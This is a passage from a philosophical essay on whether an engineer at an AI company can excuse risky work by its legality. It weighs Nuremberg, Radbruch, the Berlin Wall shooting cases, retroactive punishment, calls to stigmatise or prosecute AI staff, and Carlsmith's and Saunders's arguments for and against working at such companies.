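Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, raises a different objection. If judges could set a statute aside so easily, by calling it valid but too unjust to apply, philosophers would have no puzzle about unjust law left to discuss. This is a real difficulty for a judge, who has sworn to apply the law, but the engineer has taken no such oath and has no statute to apply. Her danger is more like one that Leslie Green draws from Hart's work. Writing in the *New York University Law Review*, Green argues that law has a vice of its own, legalism, and that it makes a kind of immorality possible. An employee who checks that she complies with every regulation and then stops thinking is a good example of a legalist.

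### What the judges meant by "moral choice"

Principle IV makes a subordinate's responsibility depend on whether he had a "moral choice", which here means freedom from compulsion, not the exercise of conscience. The phrase therefore gives less support than it seems to for drawing a moral lesson from Nuremberg. Someone who obeys to win a promotion has a moral choice in this sense even if it never occurs to him to question the order, whereas someone forced to obey at gunpoint has none, however clearly he sees that the order is wicked.

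In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg applied similar reasoning to company managers. The directors and officials of the steel firm Krupp argued that the government had forced them to use slave labour. The judges answered that even if Alfried Krupp would have lost his plant and the others their positions by refusing, this did not justify putting their own interests above those of the workers, who had no choice.

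Principle IV therefore doesn't require anyone to follow her conscience. The moral view can still be defended without the phrase "moral choice", because a test of compulsion only makes sense if people who aren't compelled are responsible for what they do. The engineer can resign at any time, so by this test she is fully responsible for her work, but the test doesn't establish whether she is doing anything wrong.

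A more serious difficulty is that the judges put German law aside because they held that international law stood above it, and never claimed to be enforcing morality. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, quotes several colleagues on this point. Antonio Cassese writes that international law can impose obligations on individuals without going through a state. Otto Triffterer adds that individuals can be punished for an international crime even if no national law makes their act punishable.

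The difference affected the judgment. The judges found that the persecution of German Jews before the war was established beyond all doubt, and they called many of the crimes of those years "revolting and horrible". But under Article 6(c), such acts were crimes against humanity only if they were connected with another crime in the Charter, such as waging aggressive war. The judges were not satisfied that the prosecutors had proved a connection, so they declined to hold that the acts before 1939 were crimes against humanity. They would have had no reason to require that connection if they had been enforcing morality.

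No international rule forbids training a large AI model. Anyone who uses Nuremberg to condemn the engineer's excuse is therefore extending the judgments to a case the judges never considered, and people who hold the moral view should admit this. They can still argue that the extension is natural, because the moral reason to refuse didn't depend on the Charter. An official who refused to help deport his neighbours in 1942 could not have relied on Article 6(c) of the Charter, which the Allies signed in August 1945.

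Arendt makes a similar point about the post-war verdicts in general. She says they presuppose that people can judge each deed afresh, without support from law or public opinion. But she doubts the judges meant anything so ambitious. She thinks they assumed that centuries of civilisation had given people a feeling for right and wrong that could not suddenly disappear, and she thinks the evidence was against that assumption. If she is right, the moral lesson demands more of people than the judges realised.

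The comparison also sets an atrocity beside a risk, which many people will find offensive. By 1943 Frick could see what would happen to people he handed over to the Gestapo. If the engineer's estimate is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that the extinction she fears will never happen.

Supporters of this view reply that the comparison is between the excuses, not the deeds. If "everyone else was doing it" can't excuse a man who joined a lynch mob, it can't excuse a student who cheated in an exam either, although the student deserves far less blame. In the same way, if "it was legal" failed to excuse persecution, it also fails to excuse a smaller or less certain wrong.

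That reply is sound, but it assumes that the engineer is doing something wrong. Nobody needs to argue that murder is wrong, and a judge can fairly expect any adult to know it. Hart thought that rules against murder, violence and theft were so basic that, for creatures like us, a legal system without them would be pointless. People agree much less about whether it is acceptable to risk a catastrophe in order to cure most diseases, for example. A person who would never have served in Frick's ministry might honestly not know what to do in the engineer's job. If the work is wrong, she may have no excuse after Nuremberg, but she needs a separate argument about risk to find out whether it is wrong.

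### The call for stigma

Some people who worry about AI regard that argument as settled and have moved on to assigning blame. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In 2025 his *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urged people to say what they believe about the dangers, loudly and often. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, replied in a comment on the forum LessWrong that this was not enough. He argued that people who think AI companies are risking everyone's lives should also say that those who work there are doing evil, and should stigmatise and ostracise them.

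Miller mainly argued that people who claim to see a threat to their children but stay polite look insincere, because parents who see such a threat denounce the person behind it. His criticism included employees who do safety work, which he considered a form of public relations. He said all the employees could redeem themselves if, after a period of shame, they blew the whistle on their employers and joined the opposition.

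He had set out the idea earlier in a competition essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) He predicted that anger at AI could grow into a global movement that stigmatises researchers, companies and funders, and that this would make AGI much less likely by 2043. In the LessWrong discussion he cited the campaigns against slavery and landmines, and argued that regulation can't work without stigma, because police and soldiers won't use force to uphold rules they don't find morally compelling.

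Several people who shared Miller's fears disagreed with him. One commenter thought it right to tell a rising young researcher that his work is evil, but usually unwise to call the researcher himself evil, because that makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually. He supported this with a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans and his wife tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Miller answered that people had been trying gentle persuasion for a decade while the salaries and the risks kept rising. Another commenter compared Miller's plan to the tactics of militant vegans and warned that when a small minority calls ordinary people evil, onlookers tend to side with the people under attack. Miller replied that most of the public was already worried about AI but didn't know that it was a majority.

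The discussion soon turned to Eichmann. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust and that he found such comparisons abhorrent. Someone else proposed two better comparisons: Edward Teller, who pushed for ever larger hydrogen bombs, and Thomas Midgley, the chemist who kept insisting that leaded petrol was safe. Midgley is a good choice because his work was legal and he did not want to hurt anybody, though he denied the danger, which the engineer accepts.

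Neither Jaspers nor Arendt gives Miller much support. Jaspers leaves moral guilt to a person's own conscience and to people close to her, so strangers on a forum are the wrong judges. Arendt would let them judge, since she had no patience with people who ask "Who am I to judge?" But she insisted that only individuals are guilty or innocent, and warned that "where all are guilty, no one is". Stigmatising a company's whole staff treats the engineer the same as a colleague who puts the risk at one in a million and another who spends her days looking for dangerous behaviour in the models. The stigma might still slow the industry down, as Miller hopes, but it would do so partly by shaming people who had done little or nothing wrong.

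Barak wrote that he works on alignment at OpenAI precisely because he takes the risk very seriously. In other words, he believes that he is doing the right thing, so he needed no excuse and did not defend himself by saying that his work was legal.

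## The view that lawful work can be judged by later law

On a third view, an employee whose work is legal today should also consider that a court may later judge it under laws written after a disaster. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, put this view forward in a 2026 essay in which she threatens AI companies' staff with prison, a much harsher penalty than the stigma Miller had in mind.

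### "Holly's basilisk"

In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore starts from a "warning shot", an AI disaster large enough to convince the world of the danger but small enough for humanity to survive. She thinks it ghastly to hope for one and reckless to wait for one. She then asks what would happen to the people responsible if, after such a disaster, governments halted the work and a 10 per cent chance of extinction suddenly felt real to everyone.

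AI staff will say that they broke no law. Elmore answers that the defendants at Nuremberg said so too. In her account, nobody had punished an attempt to exterminate an entire race before, because there was no precedent for one, but the Allies went ahead anyway. She argues that nobody has built a race of killer machines before either, so AI staff shouldn't expect the novelty of their work to protect them. She suggests calling the proceedings against them "the Berkeley trials". She thinks the companies have been supplying the evidence against themselves by talking endlessly about the danger while continuing the work, asking for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and weakening their safety commitments.

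Elmore expects a second plea, which she calls the Anthropic Defense: "the counterfactual made me do it". Employees would argue that if they hadn't built the technology, China or a less careful competitor would have. She thinks this argument persuades people who already want to work at Anthropic, but that it will sound feeble in front of the victims.

Her title adapts Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures people who knew it was possible and didn't help to build it. In her version, human survivors punish the people who did help. Elmore has noticed that people in AI worry about being left out if superintelligence arrives, but hardly ever about what would happen to them if the world stopped it.

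In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his podcast, Shapira asked her whether she wanted a retroactive law that would imprison people for working at these companies in 2026. She said it would be just to jail people for knowingly imposing a risk they openly admit, and pointed out that people can already go to jail for breaking much smaller rules, such as health codes. She wanted an international court, not vigilantes, and said she wasn't advocating executions. She suggested that prosecutors might give up prison terms in exchange for help in making the world safe. She called the essay "certainly not a full proposal" and had written it to persuade the people who would be on trial to leave now. Shapira shares most of her fears, but he thought that people who see the danger should instead get a law passed and punish whoever breaks it afterwards.

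Elmore makes a prediction and a moral claim, which are easy to confuse. Her prediction that a frightened and grieving public would want someone punished is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone would deserve punishment. If an animal rights campaigner convinces a slaughterhouse worker that future generations will put him on trial, he has a reason to change jobs, but no reason yet to think he deserves prison. Elmore also needs the moral claim, and she relies on Nuremberg for it.

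### What the Nuremberg judges answered

Elmore's history needs correcting in two places. First, the phrase "crimes against humanity" is older than the Holocaust. Britain, France and Russia used it in 1915, when they warned that they would hold members of the Ottoman government personally responsible for the massacres of Armenians. Second, much of what the Nazis did was illegal in Germany. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German judges and justice officials. The tribunal observed in its judgment (Mazal Library copy) that many of the acts before it directly violated the German criminal code. The judges could not convict anyone merely for breaking German law, but they thought that a man who knew his act was punishable at home could hardly complain of surprise when an international court tried him.

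At the main trial, the defence lawyers relied on nullum crimen sine lege chiefly against the charge of aggressive war. They argued that when Germany attacked its neighbours, no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it, and no court existed to try it. In the passage excerpted by PHDN, a French website on Holocaust history, the judges answered that the maxim is "in general a principle of justice" and does not limit what sovereign states may do. They reasoned that it exists to prevent injustice, and that punishing a man who attacks a neighbour in defiance of treaties is not unjust, because he must know that he is doing wrong.

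They also argued that the law already existed. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, Germany and many other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The Pact didn't call war a crime or set up a court, but neither did the conventions on the conduct of war, and states had long punished soldiers who broke them.

Not everyone believed this. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, quotes some of his critics in a speech reproduced in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Nuremberg in Retrospect*. One of them, Hans Ehard, the Minister-President of Bavaria, argued that the trial had not applied existing law at all, but he praised it as a guidepost for the future.

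The judges gave no such answer for crimes against humanity, the comparison Elmore needs. They applied the Charter's definition and, as the extract on PHDN confirms, read it so narrowly that they made no general finding about persecution before 1939. Much of the killing after the war began also broke the older laws of war. The judges were therefore most cautious about the newest crime, although it covered the worst acts.

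The 1947 tribunal held that the answer on aggressive war was "equally applicable" to crimes against humanity. It also required prosecutors to show that the accused knew, or should have known, that he was taking part in an organised system of persecution that shocked the moral sense of mankind, and that he would be punished if caught. Many defendants had received some warning from the Moscow Declaration of 1943, in which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin publicly promised to pursue those responsible for atrocities to the ends of the earth.

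The engineer with the 10 per cent estimate would meet only part of this test. She knows about the danger, but she doesn't know that her work is wrong the way an organiser of deportations must have known his was, because thoughtful people disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. No government has warned her of punishment. Elmore has warned her, but if a campaigner's warning counted as notice, the slaughterhouse worker would have been given notice too.

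### Radbruch's formula and the informer

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been Germany's justice minister in the 1920s, offered judges a different way to deal with wicked laws. In a 1946 essay on what he called statutory lawlessness, he wrote that enacted law should normally prevail even when it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is. But he argued that a statute must give way to justice if it conflicts with justice to an intolerable degree. And if its makers did not even aim at justice, and deliberately betrayed equality, which he saw as the core of justice, he held that it was never law.

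The formula works by removing a legal permission. Suppose a statute forbids murder and a later decree allows officials to kill members of a certain group. If a judge strikes out the decree, the ban on murder still applies and an official who killed under the decree is guilty. The engineer relies on the absence of a ban rather than on a decree, and striking out every unjust law would not create a ban.

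The best-known argument about judging such cases concerns a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband. In 1944 she reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave from the army, though no law required her to. A court sentenced him to death under statutes against undermining the regime, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 West German prosecutors charged her with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, and she replied that the arrest had been legal.

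Hart, who wanted to keep the validity of a law separate from its morality, discussed the case in his 1958 article. He believed that the appeal judges had convicted her by declaring the Nazi statute void, and he thought this hid a painful choice between leaving her unpunished and having the legislature pass an openly retroactive statute to punish her. He leaned towards the statute. He wrote that retroactive punishment was odious, but that doing it openly "would at least have had the merits of candour".

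Fuller agreed about the remedy, but for a different reason. He saw a retroactive statute as a way to mark a sharp break with the past and keep the clean-up apart from the ordinary work of the courts. He didn't think such a statute would overturn genuine law, because Nazi judges had ignored the wording of their own statutes. One of the statutes used against the husband covered public remarks, but he had been talking to his wife at home.

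Hart had relied on an incorrect summary of the case, as H. O. Pappe showed in *On the Validity of Judicial Decisions in the Nazi Era* (1960). The appeal judges had accepted that a statute might in theory be void for violating natural law, but they held that this one did not violate it. They convicted the wife under the ordinary criminal code because she had used the court against her husband when nothing obliged her to. Hart acknowledged the correction in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

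The real case is more useful to Elmore than the one Hart and Fuller argued about. Nobody had ordered the wife to act. Like the engineer, she did something that the state allowed but did not require, and the judges held her responsible for choosing to do it. But she meant to destroy a particular man, and unlawfully depriving someone of liberty had been an offence under the code since 1871. Elmore's proposal is closer to Hart's, and she was candid in telling Shapira that her trials would need a new kind of crime.

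### Shootings at the East German border

The fullest modern treatment of the problem comes from the trials that followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. The official count of people killed trying to leave East Germany was 264, and another estimate was 938. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), three former East German leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights that reunified Germany had convicted them for acts that were legal at the time. Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions were the basis for the border guards' orders. Egon Krenz joined the council in 1983 and briefly led the country in 1989. German courts had sentenced Streletz to five and a half years in prison, Kessler to seven and a half, and Krenz to six and a half.

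The European Court of Human Rights describes several of the deaths. Klaus Seifert, aged 18, stepped on a landmine in 1971 and later died of his injuries. In 1984 guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall with a ladder. He bled to death before he reached a hospital. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

The leaders relied on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids a conviction for an act that was not an offence "under national or international law" when the person committed it. All seventeen judges ruled against them, mainly because East Germany's own written law prohibited the killings. Its criminal code punished murder, and its border legislation allowed guards to shoot to stop serious crimes but required them to preserve life where possible. An unarmed person with a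 ladder was not committing a serious crime. Since 1968 the code had also barred anyone who violated human rights from pleading a statute or an order in justification. The leaders had overridden these rules with secret instructions to arrest or "annihilate" people crossing the border. The judges concluded that such a practice could not count as law, and that the men who had created it could hardly claim it had misled them.

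An ordinary guard had a stronger complaint in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), which the European Court of Human Rights decided on the same day. K.-H. W. was 20 in February 1972, when he and another guard saw Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots and kept firing. A bullet hit Weylandt in the head and he drowned. The guards each received a decoration and a bonus of 150 marks, and officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself. Two decades later a Berlin court gave K.-H. W. a suspended sentence of one year and ten months.

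He argued that he had been the last link in the chain of command and could not have foreseen a conviction. The judges said this deserved consideration and admitted that their reasoning about the leaders did not automatically apply to him. But they upheld his conviction too, by fourteen votes to three. They said that the constitution and the criminal code were not obscure, and that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated the right to life. They also held it against him that he had volunteered for three years in the army, knowing that he might have to fire on unarmed people. The Berlin court had noted that he could have aimed into the water without anyone finding out.

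The three dissenters thought this was too much to expect of him. Judge Cabral Barreto wrote that if the guard had consulted an East German lawyer, it is not hard to guess what the lawyer would have said. Judge Pellonpää, joined by Judge Zupančič, had voted against the leaders but saw the guard as partly a victim of the system they had built. He also gave little weight to the guard's having volunteered, because the guard had enlisted reluctantly at the insistence of his father, a career officer. I think the majority was right to give weight to the fact that a man shooting at an unarmed swimmer does not need a statute to know that he is doing wrong. I would side with the dissenters if the only evidence were the statute book, which the regime had taught its guards to ignore.

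Judge Bratza, who voted with the majority after some hesitation, accepted that the guard could hardly have foreseen that anyone would ever prosecute him. But he thought the guard could have foreseen that shooting a defenceless swimmer was an offence, and that only this mattered. This distinction bears directly on Elmore's argument, because the engineer has no offence to foresee, even though she may well foresee a prosecution, especially if she has read Elmore.

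### From killing to risk

In all of these cases, someone killed, imprisoned or attacked other people, or arranged for it to happen. A treaty, a criminal code or the customs of war already prohibited this, although some of the rules were clearer than others. The main thing the later judges did was refuse to accept an excuse.

Twist, in a thesis on the Nuremberg trial, rightly complains that writers have treated retroactivity as a single thing. A new court may try an old crime, a judge may throw out an old defence, or a legislature may invent an offence and apply it to the past, and these differ greatly. The border trials were of the first two kinds, but jailing the engineer for endangering humanity would require the third.

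Elmore's scenario could lead to two charges. Suppose that an AI system shuts down hospitals in several cities and ten thousand people die. Prosecutors could bring charges over those deaths without a new law, because manslaughter law already punished some reckless killing when the employees did their work. They would have to prove that a particular employee helped to cause the deaths and took an unjustifiable risk, which would be hard if that employee fixed training runs.

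The other charge would be that the employees had put the whole human race at risk. The border cases give little help here, because the guard could see the man in the water, while the engineer's supposed victims are everyone alive and she thinks the catastrophe will probably never happen. People do punish the creation of risk even when nobody dies. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. But every country also permits many dangerous activities, such as flying aircraft and storing chemicals, and legislation is needed to set limits on them, whereas shooting an unarmed swimmer is clearly wrong without it.

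Judges can sometimes extend an old offence to new facts. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of two British men for raping or trying to rape their wives, even though English law had traditionally given husbands immunity. It held that judges may clarify an offence case by case if the result fits the essence of the offence and a person could reasonably have foreseen it. Elmore might argue that judges could extend reckless endangerment in the same way to cover dangerous AI. But forced sex was already the essence of rape, and the immunity was an exception that English judges had been cutting back for years, whereas training a model does not resemble any existing crime that closely.

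### Legal limits on punishing the past

An American court would probably dismiss the charges in the Berkeley trials before hearing any evidence, because the US Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws. Justice Samuel Chase's list of such laws in *Calder v. Bull* (1798) begins with those that criminalize and punish an act that was innocent when it was done. Hart's openly retroactive statute is therefore unavailable in the United States.

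American judges also can't avoid the ban by applying a new, broader reading of an old statute to past conduct. In 1960 two Black students sat down at a drugstore lunch counter in Columbia, South Carolina, and refused to leave. The trespass statute punished people who entered after a warning, but the state's highest court upheld the students' convictions by reading it to cover people who stayed after a warning. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the students had no fair warning of that reading. The case is a reason for caution when a retroactive prosecution seems attractive, since the authorities who want one will not always be in the right.

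The constitutional ban covers punishment and leaves more room for laws that require compensation for past conduct. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease, including those who had left the industry before the statute passed. After an AI disaster, Congress could try to impose similar liability on AI companies, though the employer would normally pay, not the engineer.

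An international court would not have to follow the US Constitution, but Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains the same basic rule as the European Convention, and states may not suspend it even in an emergency. Gallant (2009), in *Nuremberg, Tokyo, and Other Postwar Cases*, argues that the Nuremberg judges stated the law of their day correctly, because this rule, nullum crimen, was not then a right that individuals could assert against states under international law. The Covenant has since made it one for people in countries that have joined, including the United States.

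Elmore could try to use an exception in Article 15, which allows punishment for an act that was already criminal "according to the general principles of law recognized by the community of nations". She could point out that most legal systems punish some forms of reckless endangerment. But the same systems permit a lot of risk, and an employee cannot tell from any general principle whether work that carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, set against possible cures and other benefits, is criminal. The exception covers only acts that nations had already recognised as criminal, which they have not yet done for such work, even if it may seem obvious that they should.

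Germany's Constitutional Court faced the same problem over the border killings and allowed an exception to the country's ban on retroactive punishment. It held, in reasoning that the European Court of Human Rights reproduces, that citizens' trust in the criminal law is strictly protected when a democratic legislature bound by fundamental rights has made that law. East Germany had no such legislature, so the guards and their leaders could not claim the full protection. The same reasoning would protect the engineer, who lives in a democracy.

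### Shklar on political trials

Someone could accept all of this and still want the trials. Judith Shklar, a Harvard political theorist who had fled Europe as a child, took this kind of position on Nuremberg in *Legalism* (1964). She thought the legal case for the trial was weak, and that its defenders were pretending when they said that aggressive war had always been a crime or that natural law filled the gaps in the treaties. But she thought a political trial could sometimes serve a decent purpose. Nuremberg put the evidence of mass murder on record, gave German lawyers and officials a way back to a legal tradition they had once shared, and replaced uncontrolled revenge.

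By Shklar's standard, the Berkeley trials would have to do some political good that outweighed the damage to the law. In 1945 Germany had little justice left to damage. In the United States a retroactive trial would break a rule against retroactive punishment that still works, and governments could find out what happened at the companies without a trial. Elmore's own suggestion that staff might escape prison by cooperating does better by this standard, because after a disaster the world would need engineers who can explain how the systems work, and people who expect prison are likely to say as little as possible. Still, Shklar's argument might hold in some futures. If millions had died and crowds were hunting AI researchers, a trial might be the most orderly option.

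### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, proposes a crime called postericide, which would meet Shapira's objection because it would apply only to the future. A person commits it by systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. McKinnon's main concern is climate change, but the definition is not limited to it.

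Unlike the crimes tried at Nuremberg, postericide does not require that anyone has died, because no trial could be held after human extinction. Its inclusion of recklessness also matters. Hardly anyone wants to wipe out humanity, so a crime that required that intention would not cover people who merely accept the risk. The International Criminal Court's usual standard would exclude the engineer for the same reason.

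The proposal leaves some terms that would be hard to define in law. "Fit to bring about" might cover a 10 per cent chance, or one in a thousand, or only a course of action that would normally end in disaster. Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was unjustifiable, so a company could argue at trial that its work made extinction less likely. A rank-and-file employee would need to know whether restarting a training run was enough to make her guilty, or whether the crime was meant only for the people who decided to build the model. A legislature could settle these points in advance, with licences or limits that she could look up, whereas a court inventing the crime after a disaster would have to settle them during the defendants' trial.

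Elmore could fairly reply that the law may come too late. The states that would have to agree to it include those competing to build the most capable systems, and in the meantime a threat of retroactive punishment might frighten a few people into leaving. But it would only work on people who believe that a future court would ignore the limits on such punishment. A treaty against postericide would give the engineer a much clearer reason to stop. If she planned to resign the day before it took effect, though, she would have to explain why the work had been acceptable until then.

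## The view that dangerous work can be justified

Some employees of AI companies could defend their work without mentioning the law. They believe a catastrophe is less likely if they do the work than if they leave it to others. They can agree with Arendt and Hart that legality excuses nobody, but they deny having done anything that needs an excuse. If they are right, their work is justified in the same way as breaking a neighbour's window to save a child from a fire.

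### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a funder where he had spent almost seven years working mostly on the risks of advanced AI. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave. In a long essay explaining his decision, he was unusually frank about what might be wrong with it.

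Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is net positive in expectation, meaning that the world does better with the company than without it when each possible future is weighted by its likelihood. A company with the most capable models can study their dangerous behaviour and publish what it finds, show its competitors what good practice looks like, and argue for regulation or a pause with the credibility of an industry leader. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He weighs these benefits against the ways Anthropic speeds up the race and the possibility that it may itself build something disastrous. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

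He knows that this thought experiment could mislead him. If Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better, and he worries that one company is absorbing too many of the people who care about safety. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because holding back a dangerous model or dropping out of the race could hurt its business more than anything else on his list.

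Carlsmith also claims that working at Anthropic could be right even if the company did more harm than good. Someone who joins a harmful organisation usually makes it slightly better at doing harm, but her own work may instead reduce that harm, like that of a doctor who treats the inmates of a brutal prison. It might still be wrong to take part in such an institution at all, whatever good came of it, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle that question in general. He relies on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are doing the right thing. Intuitions about people one likes are weak evidence, and he says the conclusion depends on whether this one is reliable.

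The engineer with the 10 per cent estimate keeps training runs going, which is the company's main business, so her work does good only if the company does. The example of the prison doctor therefore does little to justify her work, and she has to rely on Carlsmith's claim about the company as a whole.

Towards the end of the essay he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face the fact directly. In his view nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the most promising plan he knows amounts to relying on luck or having weaker AIs solve the problem. He doesn't think that new medicines and economic growth currently justify the risk. The only justification he considers viable is that someone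 else may build superintelligence anyway, and he would prefer an enforceable worldwide halt until people understand how to do it safely.

His conditions for leaving are mostly about himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wants. If he came to think joining was a mistake, he hopes he would admit it and resign. He thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do more good elsewhere. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise it. A reader of the essay asked him what conditions he had in mind.

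### Overwhelming evidence of net benefit

William Saunders spent three years on alignment teams at OpenAI before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on other people "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The evidence has to include the costs to people outside the company. Whoever gathers it must study the costs as rigorously as the benefits, and independent reviewers must check it for bias. The benefits should also exceed the costs by a wide margin in case the calculation is wrong. Saunders thinks benefits of 1.1 times the costs are not enough, but ten times might be if the errors are smaller than tenfold.

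Suppose that Anthropic makes its competitors hurry, which raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that its research and advocacy lower the chance by two. Nobody has measured either figure. The company would then make the world safer overall, but it would fail Saunders's test because a modest error in either guess would reverse the result. To reach a tenfold margin, it would have to lower the chance by ten points, which is the engineer's entire estimate of the risk.

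Carlsmith's argument doesn't pass the test either, at least as he published it. Saunders ranks types of evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes", meaning guesswork after limited use of a system. Carlsmith compares the real industry with an imaginary one and says he is less sure than he would like to be, so his argument ranks close to the bottom. But he calls it a first-pass view, and he was deciding whether to take a job, not whether to release a model.

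A defender of the job may object that the test is biased towards doing nothing. If a careful company closes for lack of overwhelming evidence and a reckless one then causes the disaster, closing hasn't saved the victims. Saunders accepts the bias because he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, which he thinks is appropriate when a failure would be unrecoverable. He is right about a person who creates the risk, such as an engineer who keeps the training runs going, since the people she endangers haven't agreed to it. A colleague who only looks for dangerous behaviour in finished models creates little risk and needs much less evidence to justify her work.

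Saunders began thinking about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its own rules. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, at which a system could endanger humanity, but did not specify whether the company would release such a system. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues urged the company to commit to not doing so, and he credits OpenAI with making that commitment. But the chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers, and the rules didn't make clear whether anyone outside the company would have a say. Saunders later lost trust in the leadership and left.

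### The lesser evil

In the 1964 talk on personal responsibility, Arendt warned that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought the Nazi regime had exploited this. Officials accepted one measure against the Jews after another, each time because they thought refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

The same could happen to an employee of an AI company. Suppose an engineer joins because the company has promised not to train a model above a certain level of danger. A competitor trains one, so her company relaxes its promise but remains the more careful of the two, and she stays. A year later this happens again. Each time she stays because her company is still better than its competitor, without comparing it with the company she agreed to join.

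Supporters of the view can answer that someone who reduces a risk isn't choosing an evil. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, and people don't regard this as an evil, even though the fire they set can get out of control. This is a good answer if the work reduces the risk. But it doesn't address Arendt's point about forgetting, because people who start with good reasons may carry on after those reasons have gone.

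The best protection is to decide beforehand when to stop. Saunders asks anyone who joins a race to write down when they would leave it, such as once they have a comfortable lead, and to have a realistic plan for leaving. For an AI company, he suggests making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said, speaking only for himself, that he wouldn't want to take part if a model capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. If the signs were unclear, he would want to know what a pause could achieve politically, and he doesn't think he can draw a line in advance. The question is hard, but someone who puts off the decision is more exposed to the gradual forgetting that Arendt describes.

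Employees who own shares in an AI company have a conflict of interest when they judge whether their work is justified. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for now, after weighing this conflict against his family's needs, his own security and what he could give away. He has said that he may give up the shares later. When readers pressed another employee about his shares, he replied that they hardly affected his judgement and that his social environment and secure, high-status job probably affected it more. He may be right, but those influences would also make it hard for him to leave.

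### "The counterfactual made me do it"

Carlsmith's remaining justification is the argument Elmore calls the Anthropic Defense and treats as the successor to superior orders. She objects that it requires Anthropic only to be "a tick above their worst competitor". Anthropic could then lower its standards as fast as that competitor did and still call itself the responsible company.

The comparison with obedience is unfair in one respect. An order doesn't show that the act will do any good, but a claim about what would otherwise happen may. Suppose a man takes a job driving a school bus on a mountain road because the only other applicant drinks. The children are safer with him driving, so his reason isn't just an excuse. If the other applicant turns out to be sober, he loses that reason. Such a claim can be false, so people who make it ought to be able to support it.

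Elmore is more convincing about how easily people make this argument. Employees of five companies can all say that they are keeping out somebody worse, but they can't all work for the most careful company. The engineer's comparison also differs from that of the bus driver, who compares himself with the person who would replace him. She compares her company with another company, although if she resigned, her replacement would probably do the same job under the same safety rules. She therefore still has to explain what she adds to the company, because her argument is only about what the company adds.

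One might also object that each company is doing what it wants the others to stop doing, so it should set an example. Carlsmith replies that some competitors have made it fairly clear that they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. Saunders would want proof. He warns against racing one's own shadow, meaning hurrying because the race feels close without checking whether it is. He also thinks companies and countries must seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, because trying takes little effort compared with racing and the alternatives can't succeed untried. A company that hasn't tried to reach an agreement with its rivals has a weak case for saying that they left it no choice.

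### Rotblat and the German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had a similar reason for working on it, with Nazi Germany as the competitor. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, found the idea of such a weapon abhorrent. But in a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he says he convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on the Germans.

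Rotblat told the story in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the bomb project*, part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has put online as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the house in Los Alamos where Rotblat was living. Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the Americans were betraying an ally.

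Rotblat didn't leave straight away. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had already doubted that his presence was justified, but went on working, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. He asked for permission to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

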